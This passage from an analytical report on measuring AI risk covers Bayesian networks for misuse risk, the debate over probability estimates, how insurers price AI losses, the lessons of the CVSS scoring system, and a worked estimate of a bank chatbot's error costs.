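Now suppose the model succeeds in the test. The chance that it is skilled and succeeds was 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, and the chance that it is unskilled and succeeds was 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. So the probability that it is skilled rises from 20% to 18/26, or 69%, and the probability of a disaster becomes

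0.69 × 5% + 0.31 × 0.5% = 3.6%

If the model had failed the test, the probability would have fallen to 0.6%. With a limit of 2%, the company could release the model if it failed the test but would need more safeguards if it passed. Analysts can also reason backwards from a disaster. If one happened before anyone had tested the model, the probability that the model was skilled would rise from 20% to 71%.

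A network can represent links that SaferAI's models mostly leave out. For example, arrows could run from skill to both the number of attacks and the damage per attack, so the two rise together. Jackson and colleagues would also add nodes for defences. They expect the early networks to be fairly small, because the number of probabilities grows quickly. A true-or-false node that depends on three other such nodes needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

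A more serious problem is the source of the probabilities. In the example, the test provides evidence about the model's skill but not about the 5% chance of a disaster if the model is skilled. If that chance were really 2%, the probability of a disaster after a successful test would be 1.5% instead of 3.6%, and the model would stay below the limit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks cope better with sparse data than Monte Carlo simulations, which typically need historical records. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest, because SaferAI ran its simulations on experts' estimates, and a network would need experts to supply the same missing figures. Researchers have built useful networks for ship collisions and for accidents that spread through chemical plants, where records are also sparse, but AI models, unlike ships, gain new abilities every few months.

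They propose ways to check a network. Experts can look for missing variables, and analysts can test whether it would have predicted real incidents from the information available beforehand. Two of their examples are from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. A network that failed to predict such events would need revision. But even if it predicted both, two incidents would be too few to show whether the right probability was 3.6% or 1%.

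### Whether untested probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can base a probability on the record of similar events, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction from AI has no such record or theory, so forecasters have only judgement to rely on, and expressing that judgement as a precise percentage makes it look more rigorous than it is.

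A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions helps little here, because rare events happen too seldom to test the forecaster's estimates of them. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and an optimist puts it at 0.01%. The pessimist's estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the optimist's implies a 99.9% chance. After ten such years, both estimates still look credible, although they differ by a factor of 100. By the rule of three, rejecting the pessimist's 1% at 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

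This argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for some of the risks in the Code, such as cyberattacks, because yearly loss statistics can at least show that a forecast is badly wrong.

The opposing argument is that companies already rely on estimates without writing them down. Suppose a company would never accept more than 10 expected deaths a year, and it releases a model that could, at worst, help someone kill 100,000 people. It has acted as if the chance of this were at most 1 in 10,000 a year. SaferAI's study of the frameworks similarly argues that a company with no explicit limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders find that implicit limit hard to examine.

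In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who study AI governance, recommended using such numbers cautiously. They want companies to state how much risk is too much and use that limit to choose their capability thresholds. For now, companies would still base release decisions mainly on capabilities, because those are easier to measure reliably than risk.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, would give the estimates more authority. In one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. They accept that qualitative ratings suit some risks better. They found that all five fields they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events.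 AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because nobody understands well enough how large models work internally. A regulator that copied only the probabilities would therefore rely on them more heavily than nuclear regulators do.

Both sides accept that the estimates are weak, but they disagree about whether writing them down makes decisions easier to correct or guesses harder to question. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible. This works for measures such as incident reporting, which cost little and are useful in either case. It works less well for deciding whether to withhold a model, which would be a serious mistake if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in a billion and clearly right if it were 1 in 10.

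The Code requires companies to make this decision, so they can't avoid some judgement about probability. The safest way to use a number is to check whether the decision changes across the plausible range. In the network example, estimates of 2% and 5% for the chance of disaster with a skilled model led to opposite decisions. If a company reported both results, the AI Office could see which figure to challenge. It couldn't see that from a report of "moderate" risk, which the Code allows.

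## Insurance: pricing AI losses with little claims history

Many insurers in 2026 are excluding AI from their policies, although some people expect them to produce the metrics that other industries lack. Insurers have a strong reason to measure AI risk because they have to price any risk they cover, rather than just call it "moderate", and they lose money if the price is too low.

### How an insurer sets a premium

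An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the number of claims per policy each year times the average claim. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies against mistakes by their chatbots, and expects 1% of them to claim each year for an average of $200,000. The expected loss is $2,000 per policy. The insurer adds a charge for uncertainty, say $500, because its estimates may be wrong and some years will be worse than average. If expenses take 25% of the premium and profit takes 5%, the other 70% has to cover the $2,500:

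premium = ($2,000 + $500) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.05) ≈ $3,571

Car insurers can estimate the frequency and size of claims from their records. For an AI insurer with 1,000 policies and ten claims after its first year, the true claim rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. At $200,000 per claim, the expected loss per policy could be $1,000 or $3,600. To know the rate to within 10%, the insurer would need about 384 claims, which would take about 38 years at ten claims a year.

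### Which risks insurers can cover

Economists and actuaries have long had lists of the conditions that make a risk insurable. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense one from 1982 into six:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | The insurer would be paying for a certainty |
| The insurer can estimate their probability and severity | The premium is a guess |
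| Losses are largely independent | One event can cause more claims than the premiums can pay for |
| The largest possible loss is limited | A single loss can bankrupt the insurer |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Nobody buys the policy, or nobody sells it |
| Customers don't cause losses on purpose or become careless | The policy encourages the harm |

They judge that hallucinations (false statements by a chatbot) meet all six conditions. This seems generous for the second condition, since they also call the severity of such losses "at least partially assessable". They treat the price as feasible because several insurers quote one, but a quote shows only that an insurer is willing to sell at that price. Other risks clearly fail some of the conditions. A company that lies to investors about its AI causes the loss on purpose, and the failure of a model that thousands of companies share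 violates the conditions on independence, maximum loss and price.

Leung and colleagues also mapped 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations. In 243, an insurer publicly claimed to cover the threat, in 91 it excluded the threat, and in 127 the policy was silent or unclear. The rest did not apply or had too little public evidence. The researchers acknowledge that 243 is an upper limit, because the map relies largely on marketing material. The map also can't show what share of AI losses insurers would pay, because a product with a handful of customers counts as much as a standard policy that most businesses hold.

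### Exclusions and dedicated policies in late 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before chatbots and don't mention AI. A policy that covers injuries or professional mistakes may also pay when AI caused them, even though the insurer didn't include AI in the price. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents under silent cover as of March 2026. That figure is hard to check because insurers don't separately record risks their policies don't mention.

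Insurers have begun to exclude AI from policies that previously didn't mention it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that one of the other two applies only to personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the other to injury and damage under cover for products and completed work.

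The form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes about how far such exclusions reach. For example, if a miscalibrated AI vision system passes thousands of defective products, the insurer might argue that the system's "pass" is a response. The manufacturer might answer that a camera that sorts good parts from bad generates nothing.

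It is still unclear how widely insurers use these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers filed, but an approved form may never appear in a policy. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. That count doesn't show whether exclusions are common without the total number of comparable policies.

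Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI sellers' guarantees that their products will perform as promised. Armilla, an agency that sells policies on behalf of insurers, covers model errors and failures of AI agents, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million of cover for hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks by AI agents. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need cover worth 10 to 100 times current limits.

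In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched an AI policy for small and medium-sized American businesses. It covers their own losses and claims by others. Its triggers include an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data, or giving inaccurate or unsafe answers (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Listing these triggers makes the policy much clearer than one that doesn't mention AI, but an insurer still has to decide, for example, how inaccurate an answer must be to trigger coverage.

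The dedicated policies have not yet produced public claims data. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI insurance products they studied had a published loss triangle, the table actuaries use to track how a year's claims grow as they are reported and settled. Armilla and AIUC had been selling policies for less than two years. Munich Re has a longer record but doesn't publish losses for its AI coverage.

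Public incident reports are a poor substitute for claims history. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues matched the threats to 3,054 incidents from 2024 to 2026. They found no incidents of model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, although the stated coverage of seven products included it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Insurers may be covering the wrong risks, but newspapers are also much more likely to report a faked video of a company's finance chief than a sales forecast that slowly becomes less accurate.

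### Simulated failures in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose to test each customer's AI system instead of waiting for claims. An insurer, or a company it hires, would run the system through simulated versions of its real work and count the failures. They give this schematic formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The tests supply the probability of a failure. Severity comes from past incidents, including similar mistakes by people, and exposure comes from how much the customer uses the AI. The next three factors adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the industry, and the chance that many customers will have losses at once.

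Suppose a shop's AI agent promises an invalid refund in 20 of 10,000 simulated conversations, or 0.2%. With 500,000 real conversations a year, the insurer should expect 1,000 such promises. If one in 50 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $1,500, the expected loss is $30,000. The insurer might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.25 for the sector and 1.1 for accumulation, which gives $33,000. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the insurer would have to include them in the margin. If that margin is 30% of the premium, the premium is about $47,000.

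The simulation provides only the 0.2%. The one in 50 depends on how often customers notice the mistake, complain and win, which the insurer would have to estimate from other records. If the true figure is one in 10, the premium is five times too low.

Simulations are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 10,000 simulated conversations causes a severe loss, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 150 severe losses a year. Trout and colleagues propose red teaming, in which specialists attack the system to find out how badly it can fail. This can show that an agent can empty a bank account, but not how often it will.

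The approach still has advantages over waiting for claims, because it measures the version of the system that the customer uses now and distinguishes between companies that use the same model with different safeguards. Trout and colleagues cite a case in which insurers priced a new technology well with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious accidents at about one per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put it at one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. However, the insurers' engineers inspected plants that would run for decades, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model several times during a one-year policy.

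Some of the people behind the proposal would profit from it. Trout, the lead author, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains a certification standard with quarterly tests. The paper discloses that three of its authors are AIUC employees, but its author list shows four. It compares AIUC's standard with three others and mentions some of its disadvantages. The other contributors include academics and staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers, who don't necessarily endorse every claim. The argument for testing could still be right. The best evidence would be a comparison of test-based prices with later claims, but no AI insurer in the study by Leung and colleagues had published the necessary claims data.

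### Pricing an agent from the record of its actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a more detailed method that prices individual tasks using the "trace", the log of every action an AI agent took. Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading a file, deleting data or moving money. It then scores each action on five qualities: whether it can be undone, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk.

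Fixed rules convert the trace's score into a probability of a claim, and combine it with the customer's assets to estimate the size of the loss. The expected claim is

probability × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × insured loss

where the insured loss is what remains after the deductible, up to the policy's limit. For example, suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $250,000 loss, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $1 million. With an attribution score of 0.8 and a 10% share for the customer, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000 = $1,440.

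Xu and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. When every customer paid the same price, the average error was $17,700 per task. Basing prices on the traces and the customers' circumstances reduced it to $569.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks because no insurer had paid any of these losses. The "correct" price came from the researchers' own rules, and the trace-based price used much of the same information. An expert review accepted 295 of the 300 loss labels it checked without changes, which suggests that the rules are reasonable, but the researchers concede that the review didn't confirm the loss amounts. On 5,000 real traces from coding agents, their score identified the riskier of two runs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

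They also applied the rules to 1,000 real coding traces to see whether human review of risky actions would prevent losses. Reviewing 18.8% of the tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, though these losses were again calculated rather than observed. Stopping a dangerous action prevents the loss, unlike a more accurate premium, which only changes who pays for it.

The strongest argument for detailed pricing is that it helps insurers avoid adverse selection, in which safer customers leave because they are charged too much for their risk. Suppose 900 customers have an expected loss of $1,000 each and 100 have an expected loss of $20,000 each. An insurer that can't distinguish them has to charge everyone at least $2,900. If the safer customers leave because that is almost three times their expected loss, the price for the other 100 rises to $20,000. To avoid this, the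 insurer needs a method that separates the two groups, even if it gets the exact amounts wrong.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions. They don't consider an agent insurable this way if it might book a flight one day and rewrite a company's accounts the next, because it doesn't build up a record of comparable tasks.

### When every customer has the same claim

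Even if an insurer could estimate each customer's risk perfectly, it would also need to know how likely customers are to have losses at the same time. Three developers supply over 80% of the AI models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders. Models from different developers could also fail together if they learned the same error from shared training data.

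Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. In the first case, the claims are independent. In the second, all customers use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing for everyone. In the third, the customers are split equally among four models that fail independently of each other. The insurer collects $1 million a year to cover claims and wants enough extra capital to survive a 1-in-200 year. Investors want 8% a year on that capital.

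| | Independent customers | Four models | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 0.004% | 96% | 99% |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | 19 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Extra capital needed | $0.9 million | $24 million | $99 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy | $72 | $1,920 | $7,920 |

The expected number of claims is the same in every column, but a policy costs $1,072 before expenses and profit if the failures are independent and $8,920 if everyone shares one model. Few companies would pay $8,920 for a 1% chance of receiving $100,000.

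Insurers normally solve this kind of problem by finding more customers. With 100,000 independent customers, the insurer would expect 1,000 claims and would rarely have more than 1,100. If the customers all share one model, all 100,000 claim in the bad year. Past claims are misleading too. An insurer whose customers share one model has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and could easily conclude that its premiums are too high.

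Real customers fall between the extremes. Trout and colleagues note that developers offer several models with different weaknesses, and that many businesses keep a second supplier as a backup. For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures that begin with the model's developer. The exclusion leaves customers uninsured against failures they can't control. It is also hard to apply, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether a false answer came from the developer's model or the customer's setup.

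Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers. They consider alternatives including industry pools, government guarantees and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, but AI has no accepted equivalent trigger. A supplier's outage that lasts for hours might cost far less than a subtle error that nobody notices for months.

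### Whether insurers will create the missing metrics

Insurers have sometimes produced good safety data. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records to develop safer practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths under anaesthetic fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that many people consider the project a major reason. But these deaths are easy to count, and the insurers shared what they knew.

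Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is much less encouraging. It has been sold for about three decades, but Trout and colleagues report that insurers kept their incident data to themselves and that policies still define a "cyber event" in different ways. Several large insurers formed a company to share data only in 2021, after a surge in ransomware had pushed up premiums. American law lets insurers pool claims data, so the main obstacle to sharing was competition.

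No reliable figure exists even for the total losses. Trout and colleagues put them in the tens of trillions of dollars and say that insurance covers 1% to 10% of them. Even 1% of $10 trillion would be $100 billion, over six times the $16 billion that cyber insurers collect worldwide in a year. Unless these figures cover very different periods, at least one must be badly wrong.

Trout and colleagues argue that the better cyber insurers reduce losses by requiring precautions such as a second login step and by scanning customers' systems for weaknesses. Their evidence is that some insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than others. In 2020, this share differed by 74 percentage points between the best and worst 25% of large American cyber insurers. But they sorted the insurers by this same share, so some would have landed in the best group through luck. They acknowledge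 that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance improves security, partly because criminals may demand more ransoms when they expect an insurer to pay.

Trout and colleagues expect insurers to share data on AI more willingly, because AI changes so fast that old claims soon lose their value. Rates of false answers are also less sensitive than details of a security breach. But shared data would also go out of date quickly, so an insurer may see little point in paying to collect it.

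Insurers might still make AI safer without a good metric, because even a crude price can deter risky activity. Suppose an insurer charges $40,000 to cover an agent that can make payments on its own, and $25,000 if a person has to approve the large ones. A company that can arrange the approvals for $10,000 a year will do so, whether or not the insurer has estimated the losses correctly. Trout and colleagues cite similar price differences in other kinds of insurance, with reductions of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear premiums based on engineers' reports.

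A flat premium gives a company no reason to add approvals, but a discount for adding them can. To offer one, the insurer must at least know which of two systems is riskier. The discount is too large if it persuades a company to spend $10,000 a year on approvals that prevent only $3,000 of losses.

An exclusion can also make a company more careful with AI, since the company must pay for its own mistakes, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI, thinks most companies that have lost their AI cover don't know it.

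## Why methods are scarce and what a usable one must provide

Insurers have too few claims to price AI risk with confidence, and most others who try to measure it lack comparable records. The table compares the seven cases so far. The reference rate is the figure an assessor judges the AI against, such as the crash rate of human drivers.

| Case | Harmful event | Denominator | Reference rate | Source of probabilities | Information from the supplier | Validation against outcomes | Who uses the result |
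|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | A crash of a given severity | Miles driven | Human drivers in the same areas | Crash counts | Mileage, which Waymo chooses to publish | Yes, because crashes are the outcome | Waymo and road-safety researchers |
| NOHARM, the medical test | A severe error in advice | 100 written cases | Ten doctors without AI | Physicians' grades | None beyond the system's answers | No | Researchers, potentially hospitals |
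| BNY's guide to metrics | A metric that misleads the bank | None | None | Staff ratings of high, medium or low | Often little about closed models | No | The bank's own reviewers |
| Training-data disclosure | None, because the index measures openness | 100 indicators | Other companies' scores | None | Companies' answers and public documents | No | Researchers, buyers and policymakers |
| SaferAI's cyber models | A successful attack | Attackers × attempts | Estimated losses without AI | Crime statistics, experts and language models | None beyond benchmark scores | No | Researchers, to compare risks |
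| The European code | Four kinds of severe harm | Left to the company | The company's own limits | Left to the company | Full, because developers assess themselves | None so far | Developers and the EU's AI Office |
| AI insurance | A claim | Policies per year | Claims for similar human mistakes | Simulated tests and judgement | Varies by customer | No public data | Insurers |

Driverless cars are the only system in the table for which every column has an entry that outsiders can at least partly check. They also do the narrowest job in the table, so they are a poor guide to how easily the method would transfer to a chatbot.

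### Why there are so few methods

The biggest gap is in outcome data. Some harms have never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate their frequency. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), add that AI changes too fast for past incidents to be a sufficient guide to future ones. Even with better record-keeping, SaferAI can't collect data on attacks that use models not yet released.

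Other harms are common, but incident records often omit AI's part in them. A bank or hospital could begin to fill this gap by adding a question about AI to its incident form. That would be easy, so missing data is a less convincing excuse for not measuring ordinary losses than for not measuring catastrophes.

Open-ended use makes the shortage worse because customers can ask a chatbot about anything, and each kind of question has its own error rate and possible harm. NOHARM has ten cases in each of ten medical specialties. If a system made no severe errors in the ten cardiology cases, its true severe-error rate in cardiology could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 300 cases per specialty, that limit would fall to about 1%, but physicians would have to prepare and grade 3,000 cases instead of 100.

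SaferAI found that people who can do such work are expensive and hard to find. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes a similar shortage inside companies. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis may have clinicians who understand medical risk but not AI, and data scientists who understand AI but have no training in risk management. When the developer replaces the model, the hospital has to bring the two groups together again.

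Supplier secrecy probably explains less of the scarcity than these other causes. Researchers produced the figures for Waymo, NOHARM and the cyber scenarios without seeing any training data. Secrecy matters more when it hides exposure, as with the mileage of Waymo's competitors, or a danger that ordinary tests are unlikely to find, such as a planted backdoor.

Companies also have reasons to avoid measurements that could show high risk. Murphy and Matthews point out that a high risk rating can delay a launch or force a team to pay for more controls, so the people who know a system best have an incentive to call its risks manageable. Vague ratings make this easy, because a manager can change "high" to "medium" in a meeting but would have to explain lowering an estimate from 4,000 expected errors to 2,000.

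### What large companies say in public

Publishing a number is even riskier. To see how much outsiders can learn, Saeri and colleagues selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model did the initial classification, and people checked the results.

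Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate 62%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, without giving a figure or describing a response. Companies acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41% of the largest 100. Only 18% acknowledged that AI might perform unreliably, and 16% that it might spread false information. These two risks are the closest to a bank chatbot's wrong answers.

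Saeri and colleagues stress that what companies disclose may differ from what they do. A company may measure its AI risks carefully and keep the results private, or publish a paragraph about discrimination and do nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders learn little from public documents, but weak evidence of how many companies measure AI risk internally. It also leaves out developers that were not listed on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

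Even so, the results are consistent with companies having little incentive to publish. The researchers think companies that disclose AI risks gain little credit and may invite criticism. A bank that announced 800 harmful chatbot errors a year would probably look worse than a competitor that had never counted. Among the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risk, but they rarely said which risk it addressed, so readers couldn't tell whether it was adequate.

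A legal duty to disclose might change this. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies required to report their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But those companies could all report in tonnes. Until AI risk has comparable units, a disclosure duty is likely to produce more written description than numbers.

### A popular score that does not measure risk

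Software security has had a common scale for two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and its history is a warning for AI risk metrics. CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. In the most widely used version, an analyst chooses values for eight properties, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a user has to click on something, and a formula turns these choices into a score.

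CVSS has been widely adopted. The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit group that owns the system, reports that the payment card industry added CVSS to its security standard in 2007. Shops that process cards had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. CVSS became an international standard in 2016.

The CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. FIRST warns against using the score alone to assess risk. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes the scores, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

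Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and would cost a company $1 million if criminals used it, but the chance of that is 0.1% a year. Another scores 6.5 and would cost $200,000, and the chance that criminals use it is 20% a year. The expected losses are $1,000 and $40,000 a year, but a company that sorts its repairs by CVSS score will start with the flaw that scores 9.8.

This mismatch is common in practice. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites an analysis of about 132,000 flaws that found no clear correlation between their severity and the likelihood that attackers would exploit them. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) compared scores with records of real attacks and concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score barely reduced risk. They found that fixing the flaws that criminals traded on black markets reduced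 risk about as much as wearing a seat belt does in a car.

CVSS scores may still carry some information about likelihood. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found that CVSS tended to give higher scores to the flaws that attackers later exploited. But the four systems agreed very little about which flaws were urgent.

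One of the four, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), does estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that the American government listed as exploited had ever scored above 50% before they were listed. Koscinski and colleagues count this as a failure of prediction. It makes EPSS a poor early warning, but it doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. If EPSS gives 100 flaws a 5% chance each and attackers exploit five of them, the forecast was accurate even though no flaw scored above 50%.

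*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users, of whom 85% found the system inconsistent but 80% called it useful. When 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. An assessment takes about five minutes on average with an online calculator, and 30% of the users in the main survey had never read the documentation.

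So practitioners will accept a doubtful number if it is quick, standard and easy to put into a rule, and they may then use it for decisions its owners warned against. The American cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal organisations to prioritise flaws by real-world risk, according to Kovacs (2026) in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*. That correction came about two decades after CVSS appeared. A single "AI risk score" could spread in the same way, and companies would find it hard to abandon once contracts and regulations referred to it.

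### What a usable metric must provide

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists five properties of a good metric. It should be reliable, giving the same value whoever takes the measurement, and valid, measuring what it is meant to measure. A difference between two models' scores should reflect a meaningful difference in risk. The metric should work for different types of model, and its value should improve when the model does.

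CVSS has violated some of these requirements. The survey shows that it is unreliable. FIRST also had to correct a formula in version 3.0 because raising one kind of damage from low to high could reduce a flaw's score from 5.6 to 5.5.

The three IBM researchers concentrated on metrics that an assessor can calculate from a model and its data. Such a metric can't include how many customers use the model, whether staff catch its mistakes or what a mistake costs. A company that wants an estimate of risk therefore needs a longer list:

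| Requirement | Obstacle it answers |
|---|---|
| A defined harmful event and denominator | People use the same AI for many purposes |
| Validity in the domain | Test scores may not predict harm, and outcome data is missing |
| Stated uncertainty | Serious errors are rare, so samples contain few of them |
| Inputs obtainable without supplier secrets | Developers disclose little |
| Response to controls | Harm depends on the people and safeguards around the model |
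| Renewal when the model changes | Old results describe a model that customers no longer use |
| Resistance to gaming | Teams and suppliers benefit from a low figure |
| Affordable cost | Experts are scarce and expensive |
| Fit with existing audit and decisions | Companies have little reason to produce a number that nobody uses |

Some of these requirements conflict. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a standard set of metrics lets buyers compare systems, but a useful assessment has to suit the system's use. For example, fairness matters for a model that approves loans but not for one that finds defects in machine parts. A reasonable compromise would standardise the form of the result and let each industry define the harmful event. Every company would report events per use, an interval and the cost per event. Banks could then compare their chatbots with each other's, but not with a hospital's.

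Piorkowski and colleagues consider the ability to send a model inputs and examine its outputs the minimum access necessary. More access allows a more thorough test, but some information may still be secret. When a published flaw comes with no details, NVD scores it 10.0, the worst possible score. An AI buyer could similarly assume the least favourable plausible value for anything a supplier won't disclose, which would give the supplier a reason to disclose more. But a high figure might then reflect missing information instead of danger, so the buyer would have to label figures based on this assumption.

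Existing methods handle controls particularly badly. Of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only two mentioned the risks that controls leave behind or create, and both did so briefly. Murphy and Matthews do include controls, in a method that replaces general impressions with 64 factors that an assessor can observe, such as how many people use a system and how sensitive its data is. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor adds a point to a rating that starts at 1. The ratings, each from 1 to 5, then go into a formula:

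risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

A system with a likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and controls rated 4 scores 2.4. The factors are an improvement on a hunch because an auditor can check them, for example by confirming whether a system holds sensitive data. The arithmetic is harder to defend, because controls rated 5 reduce the risk to zero and even the worst controls, rated 1, reduce it by 20%. Nobody has yet tested whether the scores predict incidents, and Murphy and Matthews call for such tests.

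Although they avoid probabilities, a company can estimate the current probability of an error by grading a sample of last week's conversations, provided that errors are common enough to appear in the sample. They argue that AI changes so quickly that estimates from historical data soon become obsolete, whereas an assessor can always observe a system's present characteristics. A sample of recent conversations also shows present behavior, so the estimate doesn't need years of history.

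Metrics are easier to game when assessors can choose among them. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, and a company that tries them all will probably find one that makes its model look good. It should choose the metric before it sees the results. Reporting several metrics together also helps because it shows when one has improved at the expense of the others, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

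A metric also needs a threshold before anyone can act on it. American law sets the maximum energy that a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year. Piorkowski and colleagues contrast such rules with New York City's law on AI in hiring. That law requires an independent bias audit but sets no passing mark, so an employer can comply even if the audit result it publishes is bad.

### One estimate, from sample to decision

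Suppose a bank's assistant holds 2 million conversations with customers a year. Experts grade 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find six critical errors. Staff catch 80% of critical errors before they do any damage, and each of the others costs the bank $150. The expected loss is

2,000,000 × (6 / 3,000) × (1 − 0.8) × $150 = $120,000 a year

Six errors is a small count, and if the experts graded another 3,000 conversations, they might easily find three or ten. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.07% to 0.44%, so with sampling error alone, the expected loss could be anywhere from $44,000 to $261,000.

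**Event and denominator.** Before grading starts, the bank has to write down what counts as a critical error, which could be any answer that would lead a customer to lose money or miss a legal deadline. It should also keep counting errors per conversation. With five answers in each conversation, the rate per answer would be 0.04%, which would make the same results look better.

**Validity.** The sample comes from the bank's own customers, so it is much better evidence than a benchmark. The evidence that an error costs $150 is weaker. The estimate implies 800 uncaught errors a year, and if one affected customer in ten complains, the bank should receive about 80 complaints. If it receives 300, at least one of the inputs is wrong. The $150 also covers only the bank's costs. A customer who loses money and never notices costs the bank nothing, so a regulator would want a separate estimate of customers'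 losses.

**Uncertainty.** The interval treats the 80% catch rate as exact. If the bank measured it by planting 50 errors and staff caught 40, the true rate could be from 66% to 90%. That uncertainty alone would put the expected loss between $60,000 and $202,000. If the error rate and the catch rate were both at the worst ends of their ranges, the expected loss would be about $440,000, though that combination is unlikely.

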